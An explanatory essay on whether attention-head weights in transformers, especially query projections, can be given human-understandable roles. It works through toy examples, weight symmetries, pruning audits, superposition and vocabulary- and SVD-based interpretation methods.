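# Can the Learned Weights of a Neural Network Be Given Human-Understandable Roles?

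## What does a query projection compute?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Programmers choose how many weights there are and how to arrange them, but an automatic procedure called training sets their values without labeling them. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. Much of the field's work depends on the hope that parts of a network have roles that can be described in a sentence.

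Most large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A large transformer contains thousands of tables of weights called query projections. Lecturers and textbook writers often describe such a table by a job, such as "looks for the noun a pronoun refers to". To judge a description like that, one has to know the arithmetic the table is used in, which is not very complicated.

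### Tokens, the residual stream and features

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, from a lookup table. At this stage, the token "it" has the same vector in every sentence, apart from information about its position, which some designs add here and others introduce later. In GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, each vector has 12,288 numbers.

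From there on the network keeps one vector per token, and each layer changes these vectors only by adding something it computes from them. Elhage and colleagues use the term residual stream for the running total of a token's original vector and whatever the earlier layers have added. Attention layers, which carry information from one token's vector to another's, alternate with feedforward layers, which work on each token's vector separately. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in their textbook chapter *Transformers* that attention is the only component that takes in information from other tokens. So if the vector for "it" comes to contain anything about a trophy, an attention layer must have put it there. After the last layer, one more matrix and a normalising step turn each token's vector into a probability for every token that might come next.

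A single number in one of these vectors usually stands for nothing one could name. Researchers therefore look for directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the residual stream, so that a vector lying further along the direction has more of the property. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Attention in transformers, step-by-step*, give the example of "tower", whose vector starts out generic. If "Eiffel" comes before it, one could imagine the network moving that vector towards directions associated with Paris and with things made of iron. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, make the idea precise by writing a residual vector x as a sum:

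x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + error

Each f is a fixed direction, such as one for the name of an aunt or uncle, and each a is the strength of that feature at this token. There is also a constant term, and an error term, rarely zero, for whatever the known features don't account for. The directions don't have to be at right angles, because a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition.

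### The four matrices of an attention head

A weight matrix is a table of learned numbers that multiplies one vector inside the network to give another. Each row produces one number of the output by taking a dot product with the input, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. The dot product is large and positive when two long vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions.

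An attention layer has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head uses its own four weight matrices to score earlier tokens, turn the scores into proportions, and copy information from those tokens in those proportions. Suppose a head is computing what to add to the vector of "it".

The query projection, W_Q, multiplies the residual vector of "it" to produce the query, a vector with far fewer entries. The key projection, W_K, similarly produces a key from the residual vector of each token up to and including "it". The head's score for a token is the dot product of the query with that token's key. Normally the head divides this score by √d, where d is the number of entries in the query. Vaswani and colleagues added this division because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores would make the gradients used in training extremely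 small.

A function called softmax converts the scores into proportions. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The proportions are positive and add up to one, and a token that scores a few points higher than another gets a much larger share. In a left-to-right language model, the tokens that come after "it" get no share, because a network learning to predict the next word must not have access to that word.

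The value projection, W_V, then turns each token's residual vector into a value, which is also a short vector. The head averages the values, weighting each by its proportion, and the output projection, W_O, expands the average to full length. The head adds the result to the residual stream of "it". When several heads run side by side, their contributions are added together. The original paper instead describes laying the heads' outputs end to end before one large multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent, which is why one can speak of a single head's contribution.

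The 2017 translation model had 512 numbers per token, eight heads per layer and queries of length 64. GPT-3 has 12,288 numbers per token and queries of length 128, so each query projection is a 128 by 12,288 table of 1,572,864 weights. Sanderson and Sun count 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, which makes 9,216 query projections, each with its own weights.

### Two products

The query and the key never leave the head. They exist only so that the head can multiply them together, and one can skip them on paper. Write x for the residual vector of the current token and y for that of an earlier one. The score before scaling is (W_Q x) · (W_K y), which is the same number as

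xᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) y

where the raised T marks a transposed vector or matrix, one with its rows and columns swapped. The matrix in the brackets is the query-key product. Between them, this one matrix and the residual vectors fix every score the head can give. W_O and W_V combine in the same way into the value-output product, W_O W_V, which fixes what information a token contributes if the head attends to it. McCormick, in *Patterns and Messages* (2025), describes the result as a head with two matrices in place of four, one for selecting tokens and one for the message each token would send.

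Nobody runs a model with these products multiplied out. In GPT-3, one head's query-key product would have about 151 million entries, all determined by the roughly 3 million weights in W_Q and W_K. But the products make it easier to see what depends on what. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the network on the same text, where the first records each head's attention proportions and the second holds them fixed. In the second run, a head only passes information through its value-output product. In this sense, where a head attends is separate from what it moves, and a claim about one does not establish a claim about the other.

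The algebra is exact for the plain version of attention. Kamath and colleagues note that the commonly used rotary method of encoding position changes the query and key transformations based on the tokens' positions, and that some designs normalise the residual vector first. Both make the formula more complicated but don't invalidate it. They also point out that a score is not yet a proportion, because whether a head attends to "trophy" also depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

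W_Q affects the network only through its product with W_K. A query is a list of numbers that means nothing without keys to compare it with, so any description of what a query projection "looks for" is partly a description of the key projection.

### Where the weights come from

Before training, the weights are random. *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes pretraining, the main stage of training, as repeatedly predicting the next word over a very large body of text. At each position the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The training program computes the gradient, which describes how the average loss over a batch of text would change if each weight moved slightly.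 It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. This method is called gradient descent. The loss has no term for pronouns, nouns or queries, so a query projection ends up with whatever values helped prediction, given the values that all the other matrices had at the time.

Researchers often use ablation to find out what a component of a trained network contributes. They remove the component, or set it to a neutral value, and measure how the output changes.

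### The trophy example

A head small enough to compute by hand shows how descriptions of a query projection arise. Take three tokens in this order: "trophy", a comma and "it". Let each residual vector have three numbers, with trophy = (0, 1, 0), comma = (0, 0, 1) and it = (1, 0, 0). The head has these projections:

- W_Q has rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0).
- W_K has rows (0, 1.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

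Multiplying the vector of "it" by each row of W_Q gives its query. The first row gives 2 × 1 = 2 and the second gives 0, so the query is (2, 0). The first row of W_K gives 1.5 for "trophy" and the second gives 0, so the key of "trophy" is (1.5, 0). The dot product of this query and key is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0 = 3. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way, without the division by √d.

| Token | Residual vector | Query | Key | Score from "it" | Share of attention from "it" |
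|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trophy | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 3 | 91% |
| comma | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 4.5% |
| it | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 4.5% |

The shares come from softmax. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e⁰ is 1, "trophy" receives 20.1 / (20.1 + 1 + 1), or about 91%. (With the usual scaling it would receive about 81%.)

To complete the example, let W_V pick out the second number of each vector, and let W_O put the result back in second place. The value of "trophy" is then 1 and the other two values are 0. The head adds (0, 0.91, 0) to the stream of "it", whose vector becomes (1, 0.91, 0). At the pronoun's position, later layers now receive information about a trophy.

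It is natural to describe W_Q as asking which noun the pronoun refers to, W_K as marking "trophy" as an answer, and the value-output product as delivering it. Some teaching materials use nearly this description. The University of New Mexico's *How context enters* (2026) uses the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", and explains that the query of "it" effectively asks, "which earlier noun is my referent?" Sanderson and Sun describe nouns as asking whether there are adjectives in front of them, but they call the example made up and say that what a query matrix does in practice is "challenging to parse".

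The toy head's numbers were chosen to fit its description, but the description still goes beyond them. The head's query-key product is a table of nine entries, all zero except for a 3 where the row for "it" meets the column for "trophy". The 1 in W_K doesn't affect this table because it gives the comma a key that no query in the example can match, though someone reading W_K alone could easily have thought it mattered. Nothing in the table represents nouns in general, or reference. If we read the second number of each vector as "this token is a noun", the head attends from "it" to nouns, but it can't tell which noun is the right one. Inserting "suitcase" with the vector (0, 1, 0) gives it a score of 3 as well, so "trophy" and "suitcase" each get about 48% of the attention. The head could prefer the right noun only if earlier layers had already made the residual vectors differ in some relevant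 way.

In a left-to-right model, the query of "it" also cannot depend on the words "was too big", because they come later. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a chicken that did not cross the road because it was too tired, or because it was too wide. When the model reaches "it", the text so far is the same in both cases, so the query projection cannot "find the referent". At most, a head can usefully draw on both candidates, the chicken and the road.

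The comma's query is (0, 0), so it scores zero with everything, and softmax splits its attention evenly between "trophy" and the comma itself. A head cannot attend to nothing, because the proportions have to add up to one. Half of the trophy information therefore ends up in the comma's vector, which the pronoun explanation doesn't account for. This may be harmless, or a later layer may use it. Sanderson and Sun raise the same question about their own example, asking what the query matrix does to words other than nouns, and answer "Who knows."

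We can be even less sure what a trained matrix computes, because it has no designer who could say what the first coordinate was for. Descriptions usually start from a picture of where a head attended in a few sentences. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues published a picture of two heads attending sharply from the word "its", and wrote that these heads were "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", which means linking a pronoun to what it stands for. They were right to write "apparently", because such pictures can mislead. The University of New Mexico page has an example of a head that, in one sentence, seems to link a verb to its object. On closer inspection, it tracks the next token, which in that sentence happens to be the object.

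Whether a query projection has a role that people can understand is a separate question from why its weights are hard to read. A projection with a million and a half weights might have a simple role that its entries do not display, and quite different entries could even produce the same scores. Better tools would help in that case. But a given W_Q's contribution may have no short description, or a different one on every kind of text, or the matrix may make sense only together with others. The entries could look equally meaningless whether or not there is a simple role to find.

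## What does training settle about the weights, and what does it leave open?

The loss depends on the weights only through the probabilities the network gives to the next token in its training text. Two settings of the weights that give the same probabilities on that text therefore have the same loss, however much their entries differ. The loss alone doesn't determine which of the two training ends at.

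Some changes to the weights preserve the output on every possible input. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, call these functional symmetries and note that they must also preserve the loss. These symmetries are a narrower case than networks reaching the same accuracy by different computations, because even the attention proportions stay the same. Attention has a large family of such symmetries, which make it hard to say what a query projection does on its own.

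### Rewriting a query projection

The simplest case is to double every entry of W_Q and halve every entry of W_K. Each query becomes twice as long and each key half as long, so their dot product stays the same. More generally, take any square matrix A that is invertible, meaning that some other matrix A⁻¹ undoes it. Then replace

W_Q by A W_Q, and W_K by (A⁻¹)ᵀ W_K

The score between a current token x and an earlier token y becomes

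(A W_Q x) · ((A⁻¹)ᵀ W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ Aᵀ (A⁻¹)ᵀ W_K y = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

The two matrices in the middle cancel, because Aᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹A, which leaves every vector unchanged. The queries and keys have therefore changed without changing any score. This is true for any x and y, so it holds for any text.

We can try this on the trophy head. Let A have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Its inverse transpose has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), so the first row of the new W_K is the old first row minus the old second row.

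| | Original head | Rewritten head |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W_Q | (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) |
| Rows of W_K | (0, 1.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1.5, −1) and (0, 0, 1) |
| Query of "it" | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Key of "trophy" | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| Key of the comma | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Key of "it" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Scores for "trophy", comma, "it" | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |

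With the new W_K, the comma's score is still 2 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = 0, so the head has not learned anything about punctuation. Someone reading the matrix would probably say that its first row compares nouns with commas, though, and might conclude otherwise. Flipping the sign of the first row in both original matrices also leaves the scores at 3, 0 and 0, but the row of W_K that seemed to detect nouns now seems to detect their absence.

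Some facts about W_Q stay true whichever A we choose, because A can mix the rows of W_Q but can't bring in anything that none of the rows contains. In every such version of the toy head, W_Q ignores the second and third numbers of the residual vector, so the head's queries don't depend on whether the current token is a noun. In general, W_Q determines which directions in the residual stream can affect the queries, but leaves open how the individual query entries combine them. This is useful to know, but it is much less than a description of W_Q's role.

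In GPT-3, A would be a 128 by 128 matrix, and its 16,384 entries equal about half a percent of the 3.1 million weights in one head's W_Q and W_K. In *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) derives that the undetermined share is 1/(2H) in the standard design with H heads, so a single full-width head would leave half of these weights undetermined. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) counts about 1.47 million redundant parameters in the whole of GPT-2, or 1.3% of its 117 million. These percentages are small because they count independent choices, but a typical A changes every entry of W_Q.

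The value and output projections have the same freedom. Replacing W_V by B W_V and W_O by W_O B⁻¹, for any invertible matrix B of the right size, leaves the product W_O W_V unchanged. In the trophy head, the value of "trophy" could be −4 instead of 1 if W_O multiplied it by −1/4. Reordering the heads in a layer doesn't change the layer's output either, because the layer only adds up their contributions.

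Many models also add a bias, a fixed vector of learned numbers, to each query and each key. Morrow shows that the key bias has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every score for a given query and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In Morrow's training runs, the gradient for the key bias was zero up to rounding error, so the loss provided no signal for changing it.

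### Rotary encoding and shared keys

Most current designs narrow this freedom by using rotary position encoding, which groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score becomes xᵀ W_Qᵀ R W_K y, where the rotation matrix R depends on the distance between the two tokens. Because R is between the two projections, A cancels only if it commutes with R (AR = RA) at every distance.

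*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives which matrices can do this. If every pair rotates at its own speed, A can only rotate and scale each pair separately, which leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384 for a head with 128 query entries. If some pairs share a speed, A can also mix those pairs with each other.

This restriction rules out the A used above, but it doesn't make the toy matrices readable. The head's two query entries form one pair, so we can still rotate and stretch them, here by 45 degrees, using the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). The new W_Q has rows (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the new W_K has rows (0, 0.75, −0.5) and (0, 0.75, 0.5). Both key rows now mix nouns with commas, and the scores are still 3, 0 and 0. Rotary encoding does settle which pair of entries carries which information, because pairs that turn at different speeds respond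 differently to distance.

Many models also save memory by having several heads share one key projection, a design called grouped-query attention. The heads in a group must then all use the same A, because the single W_K they share has to cancel it. One layer of Llama 2 70B has 64 heads in 8 groups, with queries of length 128. Morrow calculates that separate keys would leave 1,048,576 free numbers in that layer's query and key projections, and that shared keys reduce this to 131,072. Including the model's rotary encoding reduces it further, to 1,024. Sharing also makes comparisons within a group meaningful. For example, if two heads in a group have identical query projections, the projections remain identical under every allowed rewriting.

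### Are there any other changes?

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, rule out further symmetries for a single attention layer. They restate a 2025 theorem for plain attention and prove a new one for the rotary version. In both cases, if two layers give the same output on every sequence, they have the same number of heads, and the first can be turned into the second by reordering heads and applying the changes described above. Nguyen and Montúfar prove a similar result for shared keys without rotary encoding, but only for settings close to a given starting point.

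The theorems need two main assumptions. The four matrices of every head must have full rank, meaning that each uses all the dimensions available to it, and no two heads may compute scores in exactly the same way. Tran and colleagues point out that randomly chosen weights satisfy such conditions with probability one. Trained weights aren't randomly chosen, though, and the trophy head breaks the first assumption because the second row of its W_Q is zero. Replacing the second row of its W_K with (5, 0, 0) wouldn't affect any score, and no choice of A produces that change.

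The theorems also treat the layer in isolation. A whole network has at least one more symmetry, because you can rotate the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or adds to it without changing the network's output. The details depend on how the network normalises its vectors. According to Tran and colleagues, nobody has yet given a complete list of symmetries for a deep network.

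Their experiments suggest that training does produce different versions of similar heads. They retrained the first attention layer of small image and text classifiers from different random starting weights, keeping the rest of the network fixed. Mixing the weights of two retrained layers made the model perform worse than either one did. Matching the order of the heads left roughly 40% to 95% of this loss. When they also looked for the A and B that best aligned each pair of heads, only 7% to 12% remained. The same alignment did not work when they retrained entire models on larger datasets such as WikiText-103, either because those models differed in ways these symmetries don't cover or because the matching wasn't good enough.

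### How the optimiser and weight decay choose

Equivalent settings of the weights give the same loss, so the choice between them depends on other parts of the training procedure. With plain gradient descent, the random starting weights matter a great deal, because the gradient never has a component along a direction in which the loss is flat. *Your Query Is My Key* (Sidharth SS, 2026) derives this property of the gradient for W_Q and W_K from the basic rules of matrix calculus and confirms it numerically to about fourteen decimal places.

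As a result, very small gradient steps preserve the matrix

W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ

which measures the imbalance between the two projections. Its first entry is the squared length of W_Q's first row minus the squared length of W_K's first row. This is 4 − 2.25 = 1.75 for the original trophy head and 4 − 3.25 = 0.75 for the rewritten one, so gradient descent with tiny steps could not carry the head from one version to the other. Nguyen and Montúfar show that such conserved quantities are fewer than the free directions. A pair of 2 by 2 matrices has four free directions and only three conserved quantities, and a rotation supplies the missing one. The starting imbalance therefore narrows down where training ends without fully determining it.

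In practice, developers mostly use more complicated optimisers, such as AdamW, which adjusts the size of its steps for each weight separately. Its path therefore depends on the coordinates in which the projections are written. Morrow trained a small language model on Shakespeare's text for 5,000 steps with several optimisers. Plain gradient descent kept the imbalance nearly constant, while AdamW changed it considerably, most in the earliest layer. Morrow then reset each pair of projections to a balanced but equivalent version every 200 steps of AdamW, and the overall loss was about the same as without the resets.

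Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, also favours some settings over others, namely those with a small sum of squared weights. For W_Q and W_K together, this sum is 7.25 in the original trophy head and 12.25 in the rewritten one. The smallest sum that gives the same scores is 6, reached by replacing both the 2 and the 1.5 with √3 and deleting the useless 1. Weight decay thus gives some reason to expect tidier matrices. But rotating the queries and keys together doesn't change the sum, so weight decay doesn't favour any rotation over another. In Morrow's runs, adding weight decay to plain gradient descent slowly reduced the imbalance.

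Weight decay also affects what the head computes. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, explain that penalising the squares of the two projections amounts to penalising the total strength of the independent components of their product. This tends to remove weak components, which lowers the product's rank. They found a significant reduction in rank in trained models, and report that forcing the rank down can harm language models. The size of the effect depends on the strength of the decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found query-key products of nearly full rank at the default decay of 0.1, and about half that rank at 1.0. The theorems' full-rank assumption may therefore be reasonable at ordinary settings, but it needs checking when decay is strong.

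A designer can also break the symmetry on purpose. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, added random, untrained query and value biases, which give each head's internal space a preferred direction. In models with 124 million parameters, this improved the results of simpler optimisers. Some heads also used the new direction to amplify recognisable classes of tokens. So directions inside a query can acquire a meaning if the architecture provides a fixed reference for them, which standard attention lacks.

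### Kim's audit

This ambiguity can mislead even people who aren't trying to interpret weights. Engineers often estimate a head's importance from the size of its gradients, for instance when deciding which heads to prune, or delete, to make a model smaller. Suppose we make a head's W_Q ten times larger and its W_K ten times smaller. The head behaves exactly as before, but a small change to an entry of W_K now affects the scores ten times as much, so the gradient for W_K is ten times larger. The gradient for W_Q is ten times smaller.

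Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested how much this matters. The audit takes a trained model and scales each head's paired projections in opposite directions, using a different factor for each head. It checks that the model's outputs are numerically unchanged before comparing the gradients and the decisions that follow from them. Kim also proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads by raw gradient size, provided each head can be scaled independently and neither of its two gradients is zero. Rescaling can also make a single head's gradient score arbitrarily large.

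Kim ran 66 audits on individual attention layers of text classifiers, using tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language tests. In the median audit, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients was still in the top three after rescaling. When Kim ranked heads by ablation instead, the top three stayed the same in all 66 audits.

The most striking result came from ELECTRA, a text model trained here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Kim pruned the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from the original model, and did the same with a rescaled copy that made identical predictions. The two lists differed in four heads. After pruning, the original scored 50.92%, close to guessing, and the rescaled copy scored 94.84%, so we can't assume that the weights produced by training give a more reliable ranking than rescaled ones.

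This was the largest gap in 14 audits of that type, and Kim chose the scaling factors deliberately. The eight publicly released models Kim examined were already fairly well balanced, and factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 were enough to equalise their paired projections. Still, mild rescaling of the value and output projections led to an accuracy gap of almost 18 percentage points on another task. Some compression tools also rewrite the weights, without changing what the network computes, before anyone computes a gradient. Balancing the projections first made the two copies agree in every audit, though Kim notes that they can agree on a bad choice of heads.

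### The query-key product as the unit

Attention heads could still have roles, because none of these rewritings changes the query-key product or the value-output product. (With rotary encoding, each distance between tokens has its own query-key product, but the allowed changes preserve all of them.) Kim likewise treats the products as what belongs to the head and the separate projections as one way of writing them down. A claim about the product, such as "From 'it', this head prefers nouns", is equally true of every version of the trophy head, whereas "The first row of W_K compares nouns with commas" is true of only some, although they all do the same thing.

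Researchers who want to describe W_Q separately could agree on a standard way of writing it. Morrow shows that the query-key product always splits into matched pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side, with the directions on each side at right angles to each other. If the pairs all have different strengths, this fixes the rows of W_Q except for their order and signs. But researchers would have to start from the product to find this version, the convention would be their choice, and a description of one row would still describe only half of a pair.

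Queries and keys are not interchangeable, despite the redundancy. Sidharth SS considers a head that uses the same matrix for both. Any two tokens would then score each other equally, and no token could give itself a negative score. The trophy head could not work this way, since its product gives 3 when "it" is the query and "trophy" is the key, and 0 when they are swapped. Training does settle this asymmetry, which is a property of the two matrices together.

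Even the entries of the product depend on the coordinates the network uses for its residual stream. If we rotated the whole stream and adjusted every matrix to match, the single 3 in the trophy head's table would spread out over several entries. The directions that represent "it" and "trophy" would rotate too, so the product would still give that pair a score of 3. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) separates this change of coordinates from the redundancy inside a head, and lists the two products as the quantities that stay fixed under that redundancy.

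## Why do large weights not show what a network does?

Equivalent versions of W_Q and W_K have the same query-key product, so the product is a natural place to look for a head's role. It gives a score to each pair of features, such as "pronoun" in the current token and "noun" in an earlier one. Researchers call a number like this a virtual weight, meaning the direct effect of one feature, token or position on another, found by multiplying the matrices between them. A virtual weight connects two things that people can name, and some of a network's largest virtual weights do show what the network does. Others have no use, mainly because features have to share dimensions.

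### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and the network needs three features, so it has to store them in superposition. Their directions are as far apart as possible when they are at 120 degrees to each other:

- pronoun = (1, 0)
- noun = (−0.5, 0.87)
- punctuation = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others.

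*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. If only the pronoun feature is present, a network using our three directions stores (1, 0). The dot products of this vector with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The network then replaces negative numbers with zero (an operation called ReLU), which gives the right answer. If the pronoun and noun features are both present, the network stores their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and recovers 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features come back at half strength. The virtual weights of −0.5 between different features have no purpose. The same weights are harmless in data where features occur one at a time but cause errors where features occur together.

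The same thing happens in attention heads. Suppose we want a score of 3 when the current token is a pronoun and the earlier token is a noun, and 0 for every other pair. The obvious query-key product gives each pair 3 times the overlap of the current token with the pronoun direction, times the overlap of the earlier token with the noun direction. It produces these scores:

| Current token | Earlier noun | Earlier punctuation | Earlier pronoun |
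|---|---|---|---|
| pronoun | 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| noun | −1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| punctuation | −1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Pronouns still attend mostly to nouns, but eight unneeded connections have also appeared. In the original trophy head, the comma split its attention evenly between "trophy" and itself. Here only about 10% of its attention goes to "trophy", and a reader of the table might conclude that the head has a rule about punctuation. Because the three directions add up to zero, the scores in every row and column must too, so no other choice of W_Q and W_K could leave the 3 as the only nonzero score.

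An interference weight is a virtual weight that is a by-product of superposition and is irrelevant or harmful to the network's predictions. We can't remove interference just by ignoring small weights, because some interference weights are larger than useful ones. The accidental weights in the table are up to half the size of the intended one, so the largest of them would be larger than a second, useful connection with a strength of 1.

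Olah and colleagues found this kind of overlap in a larger toy network, trained to imitate a known set of connections among 128 features using only 16 dimensions. They also trained a simpler network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, twice from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

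### Projecting weights onto the vocabulary

In a language model, the features themselves are usually unknown, so researchers have looked for ways to read weights without them. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, proposed translating weight matrices into tokens. A token's embedding is its vector in the network's lookup table. For two tokens with embeddings e₁ and e₂, one can therefore calculate

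e₁ᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) e₂

This is the score the head would give the pair if each token's residual vector were only its embedding. Applying the same method to the value-output product shows which tokens a head makes more likely when it attends to a given token. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so each head has about 2.5 billion pairs. Dar and colleagues looked at the 50 with the highest scores.

They picked a few of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium by hand and found lists of pairs related to geography, gender, spelling, parts of speech or particular topics. Some query-key products also gave readable lists. They also trained the top layers of a smaller GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the changes in the weights. The changes to W_Q, W_K and W_V often pointed to words like "amazing" and "incompetence", while those to W_O did not.

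The rest of the evidence was more mixed. Dar and colleagues drew their feed-forward examples from the roughly 5% of weight pairs whose input and output sides shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens. They also tried to attach a trained review classifier to a different model by translating through the vocabulary. Three of eleven attempts reached about 70% accuracy, and the others did no better than guessing.

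Dar and colleagues also project single rows of W_Q onto the vocabulary, which gives a list of tokens for each row. These lists can differ between equivalent versions of the same head, and only the lists for the full product of the query and key matrices stay the same.

Elhelo and Geva tested the projection of value-output products much more systematically in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024). They took 20 relations, such as country to capital, and measured how often a head's projection put the right answer near the top. Then they ran the model on prompts like "This is a document about England" and checked whether the same heads promoted "London". For most relations in Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the two measures was above 0.7. For noun to pronoun, it was 0.89 when they made the head attend only to the noun and 0.79 when it could attend to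 the whole prompt. For a word's last letter, letting the head attend to the whole prompt lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.36, which suggests that some heads do different things in different contexts.

They also ablated the heads that the projection had picked out. Accuracy on the noun-to-pronoun task fell from 88% to 46%, but only to 86% when they removed random heads instead. This is good evidence that the projection can find heads that matter, but it concerns what a head moves, not how its query-key product selects tokens.

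Elhelo and Geva identify two problems with reading only the highest scores, as Dar and colleagues did. Tokens with long embeddings score high for that reason alone, and a handful of tokens may produce the whole list. Elhelo and Geva instead looked first for the tokens whose embeddings the head stretches most. In GPT-2 XL, the resulting lists barely overlapped with lists of the highest scores, so a head's apparent subject can depend on how one chooses the entries to read.

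Results for feed-forward layers support the same conclusion. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) tried to describe neurons, the individual units of these layers. Their baseline on Gemma-2, which repeatedly took the top tokens from the plain projection and set them aside, worked no better than chance. Their new method searches for directions close to the neuron's weights that affect a few tokens very strongly. Descriptions based on these directions correctly predicted what would activate the neuron 46% to 71% of the time, against 17% to 25% by chance. The gains were largest in the middle and late layers. This makes sense because the projection assumes that a network's internal vectors use the same directions as its vocabulary, which the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists as the projection's main limitation.

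### Singular value decomposition

The other common approach is to let the matrix itself suggest which directions to look at. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into matched pairs of directions, like those that Morrow used to fix a standard version of W_Q. The strength of each pair is called its singular value. For a query-key product, the score becomes

σ₁(x · u₁)(v₁ · y) + σ₂(x · u₂)(v₂ · y) + …

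where each σ is a singular value, each u is a direction for the current token x, and each v is a direction for the earlier token y. One can then project the directions with the largest singular values onto the vocabulary.

Millidge and Black of the AI company Conjecture did this for GPT-2 in November 2022. They considered the headline results of Dar and colleagues "quite cherrypicked", since most neurons they examined had no clear subject, and hoped that singular vectors would more often have one. In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, they judged about 70% to 80% of the top 50 directions to be interpretable. One head's value-output product had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Random matrices produced no such directions. Deleting a direction associated with fire from a head made the model less likely to predict the word "fire" where it fit the prompt,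 but deleting a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

The method was much less successful on query-key products. Millidge and Black suggest that these may deal with syntax more than meaning. For example, a head that attends to whichever token followed an earlier copy of the current one does the same thing whatever the token is, so its directions would look meaningless as lists of words. If Millidge and Black are right, an unreadable list doesn't show that a query-key product lacks a simple role.

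A readable list is not proof of one either. A commenter on their post pointed out that singular value decomposition also finds meaningful groups of words in a table of how often each word appears in each document. Another noted that directions with nearly equal singular values are unstable, because a little noise can mix them. The method can also find only a limited number of directions. In our example, it could return only two, at right angles to each other, although there are three features and they are not at right angles.

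In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when the method should still work for query-key products. They trained toy networks with known features and found that the singular vectors aligned with the features that determined attention, as long as those features did not outnumber the head's dimensions. When there were more, some features had to share a direction, but most singular vectors still matched a feature. They also proved that the alignment is exact if a single pair of features determines attention and the features are spread evenly over the space.

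Nobody has a list of the true features of GPT-2 or Pythia, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory instead. If singular vectors match features, only a few terms of the sum above should account for a head's preference for one token over the others. They looked at heads that help work out who receives something in a sentence. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were usually enough, but not after they rotated the singular vectors at random. However, the largest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values, so someone who looked only at the largest singular values would have missed them.

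A term with a large σ contributes nothing if the tokens contain neither of its directions, and a term with a small σ can determine the score if they contain both strongly. *Small Singular Values Matter*, a 2025 study of pretrained transformers, found signs of learning among both the largest and the smallest singular values, where the weight matrices differed most from random ones.

Weight size can also mislead comparisons between attention heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares two ways of finding heads that pass information to each other. A standard score gives more importance to directions with large singular values, while their score measures only the overlap between directions. In GPT-2 small, their score found more of the connections that earlier experiments had established.

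### A one-layer transformer written out in full

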